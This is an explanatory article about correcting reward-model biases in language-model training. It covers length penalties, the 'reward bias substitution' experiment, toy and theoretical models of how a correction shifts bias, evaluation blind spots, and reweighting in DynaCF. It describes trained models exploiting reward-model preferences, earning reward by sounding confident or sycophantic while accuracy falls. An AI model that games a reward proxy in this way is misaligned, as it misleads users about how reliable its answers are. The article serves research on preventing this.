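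### Penalizing length during training

A developer who has measured how much a feature raises ratings may want to subtract that amount from the reward before training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Max Lamparth and colleagues tested a simple correction of this kind, a length penalty.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model with 3 billion parameters, to write answers that a reward model scores highly. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training shifted it toward the better-scoring ones while a second term kept it close to the starting model. The reward was

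reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

The penalty λ was 0, 4 or 8, so the highest setting subtracted 8 points for every 100 tokens. The researchers ran each setting with four random seeds. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions and on open trivia questions, where the models also had to state how likely their answers were to be right.

| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
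|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers by 17% at the highest setting, as intended. But the model also got more open questions wrong, stated more confidence in its answers, and became worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems, so the penalty is responsible. All of these changes are statistically significant at λ = 8, but at λ = 4 the evidence that accuracy fell or confidence rose is weak.

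Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their interpretation, the model could no longer earn reward by writing more, so it earned reward by sounding sure. This is plausible because earlier research found that reward models tend to score confident answers higher, as people often do.

The experiment provides stronger evidence for the side effects than for this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points; confidence rose by only 4. The researchers did not check whether confidence earned the trained models more reward, or whether the models refused more questions. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. At λ = 8 the interval runs from 29% to 52%, which suggests that the four runs differed a lot. All twelve runs used the same starting model, reward model and training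 prompts, and no person rated the answers.

### How a correction can move a bias

Suppose a reward model cares about two features, length and confident wording, and scores four kinds of answer as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Share of original answers | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, hedged | 45% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Long, hedged | 45% | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Short, confident | 5% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
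| Long, confident | 5% | 7.0 | 5.2 |

Length adds 2 points to the rating of a hedged answer and nothing to that of a confident one. Because 90% of the original answers hedge, the average effect of length is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 points. The developer subtracts 1.8 from the rating of every long answer, which leaves long hedged answers 0.2 points too high and long confident answers 1.8 points too low. On the original answers, the corrected score has no length bias on average, since 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1.8) = 0.

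Before the correction, a model could score 7 with a long, hedged answer. After it, only short, confident answers score 7, so training moves the model toward them. Once 90% of its answers are confident, the average effect of length on the corrected score is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−1.8) = −1.6. The developer measured the effect of length correctly, but on the mix of answers the model wrote before this training.

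The weight on length changes here because its effect depends on the wording. Lamparth and colleagues show that a correction can have side effects even when every weight stays the same, as long as the features are correlated in the starting model's answers. In their simplest case, the features follow bell curves and the score is a weighted sum of them. Removing length from the score then changes the average of another feature by

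−a · ρ / β,

where a is the weight that length had, ρ is the correlation between length and the other feature, and β is how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Everything is in standard deviations. If the starting model's longer answers tend to be less confident, with ρ = −0.5, and if a and β are both 1, confidence rises by 0.5. Rewarding length had also been rewarding the hedges that came with it, and the correction removes that counterweight.

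### Why a test on the original answers can miss the failure

Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a failure may be undetectable from the answers used to evaluate a correction. They construct cases with the same reward model, correction and evaluation answers, but different starting models. Length, confidence and quality are unrelated in the evaluation answers. The table adapts their construction, with β = 1 and the signs chosen so that confidence rises, as it did in the experiment.

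| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confidence |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Shifted bias |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The first two columns show correlations in each starting model's answers. Any score computed on the evaluation answers, including ranking accuracy and the remaining correlation with length, is the same in all four rows. Knowing the true quality of every evaluation answer wouldn't distinguish the rows either, because they differ only in what the starting model tends to write.

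The theorem shows only that an evaluation can mislead in this way, and it applies only when the evaluation answers come from a source other than the starting model. If they do come from the starting model and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate what training will produce by giving high-scoring answers more weight. This estimate is poor when training favors answers that the starting model rarely writes.

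Tests based only on rankings also don't measure the scale of a reward model's scores, which affects training. Doubling all the scores leaves every ranking unchanged but makes the reward count twice as much relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A correction usually changes the spread of the scores, so it can change the result of training even when ranking accuracy stays the same.

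The researchers also looked for this gap in two published length corrections, using five reward models. For each prompt, a small model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked the best, which imitates training but takes less compute. One correction fits a curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Picking the best answer only involves comparing answers to the same prompt, so the correction had removed a correlation that didn't affect which answer was picked.

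Judged by length-controlled win rates, this correction made the chosen answers worse for two reward models, better for two and about the same for one, with all differences under 2 points. On math problems, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with one reward model and changed by less than a point with the others. The other correction, from *One Bias After Another*, reduced the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval for all five reward models and improved the win rate for four. The comparison shares three authors with that paper, though it also reports that the fifth reward model did clearly worse with their method, with a win rate of 46.2%.

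### Measuring the retrained model

*Reward Bias Substitution* proposes training one model with the correction and one without it, then comparing their answers on quality and on each feature that should not matter, including features the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the comparison with at least two different starting models. If full training is too expensive, developers can pick the best of many answers instead.

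They prove that these measurements are enough to tell the outcomes apart, which is true almost by definition because the outcomes are defined by the change in quality and the changes in other features. The hard part is measuring those changes. Their own experiment would have looked like a success if multiple-choice accuracy had been the only measure of quality. Measuring only three features also can't detect a shift to a fourth.

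If quality falls, the developer can try subtracting only part of the feature's effect. If a partial correction improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If no partial correction helps, the feature was probably a real sign of quality, as length is when the extra words contain needed facts.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none supplied the evidence their own method requires. They counted five works in which quality fell in at least one setting, twelve that reported better quality without tracking enough other features, and thirteen that did not allow a conclusion. For two of the five, the evidence of a fall comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests of the two length corrections. They classified the works themselves against a standard they had just proposed, and some cases needed judgment. They counted one drop in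 win rate as significant although the original paper describes it as not significant. The survey establishes that the evidence is missing, but not that most of the corrections failed.

### Applying an estimate to new answers, prompts and raters

Transportability is the statistical term for whether an effect found in one setting holds in another. If the effect differs between groups of answers, the average in a new setting depends on how common each group is there. In the earlier example, flattery adds 0.2 points to a good answer and 0.8 to a poor one. When half of the answers are good, the average effect is 0.5. If training makes 90% of them good, it falls to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. A developer who keeps subtracting 0.5 for every compliment will then subtract 0.3 points more from a good answer than the compliment added.

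This calculation works only if the effect within each group stays the same and the old data contain answers of every new kind. Training tends to violate the second condition because it pushes the model toward high-scoring answers, including kinds that were rare or absent in the old data. The old ratings provide no comparison for those answers, which is the overlap problem again.

A length penalty might also affect sycophancy differently depending on the prompt, increasing it in advice about quarrels and reducing it elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. But in Keough's audit, more sycophantic answers tended to be longer. In the training experiment,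 the share of correct answers that the model abandoned when a user objected showed no clear trend across the three penalties (58%, 65% and 60%).

A rater's sensitivity to a feature can also change, and for a reward model it changes during training. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, trained reward models on human preferences while giving less weight to pairs in which the score depended heavily on surface features. To find these pairs, they made small rule-based edits to the preferred answer, for example to its formatting or wordiness, and recorded how far the score moved. They then tested how well the reward models picked the better of two answers:

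| When the weights were computed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No weights | 69.0% |
| Once, before training | 66.4% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 67.7% |
| Throughout training | 73.1% |

Weights from an untrained reward model did harm, which is unsurprising because the model hadn't yet learned any preferences. But weights computed after the warm-up also did worse than using no weights, so an outdated correction can be worse than no correction. Liu and colleagues did not train a chatbot with these reward models or test how people's sensitivity changes.

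People's reactions may change as well. A user who enjoys an occasional compliment from an assistant may learn to ignore compliments that appear in every answer. Votes collected before an update would then overstate how much people will like the updated model. OpenAI acknowledged relying too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. To measure this, it would have to follow people who have used the new version for some time.
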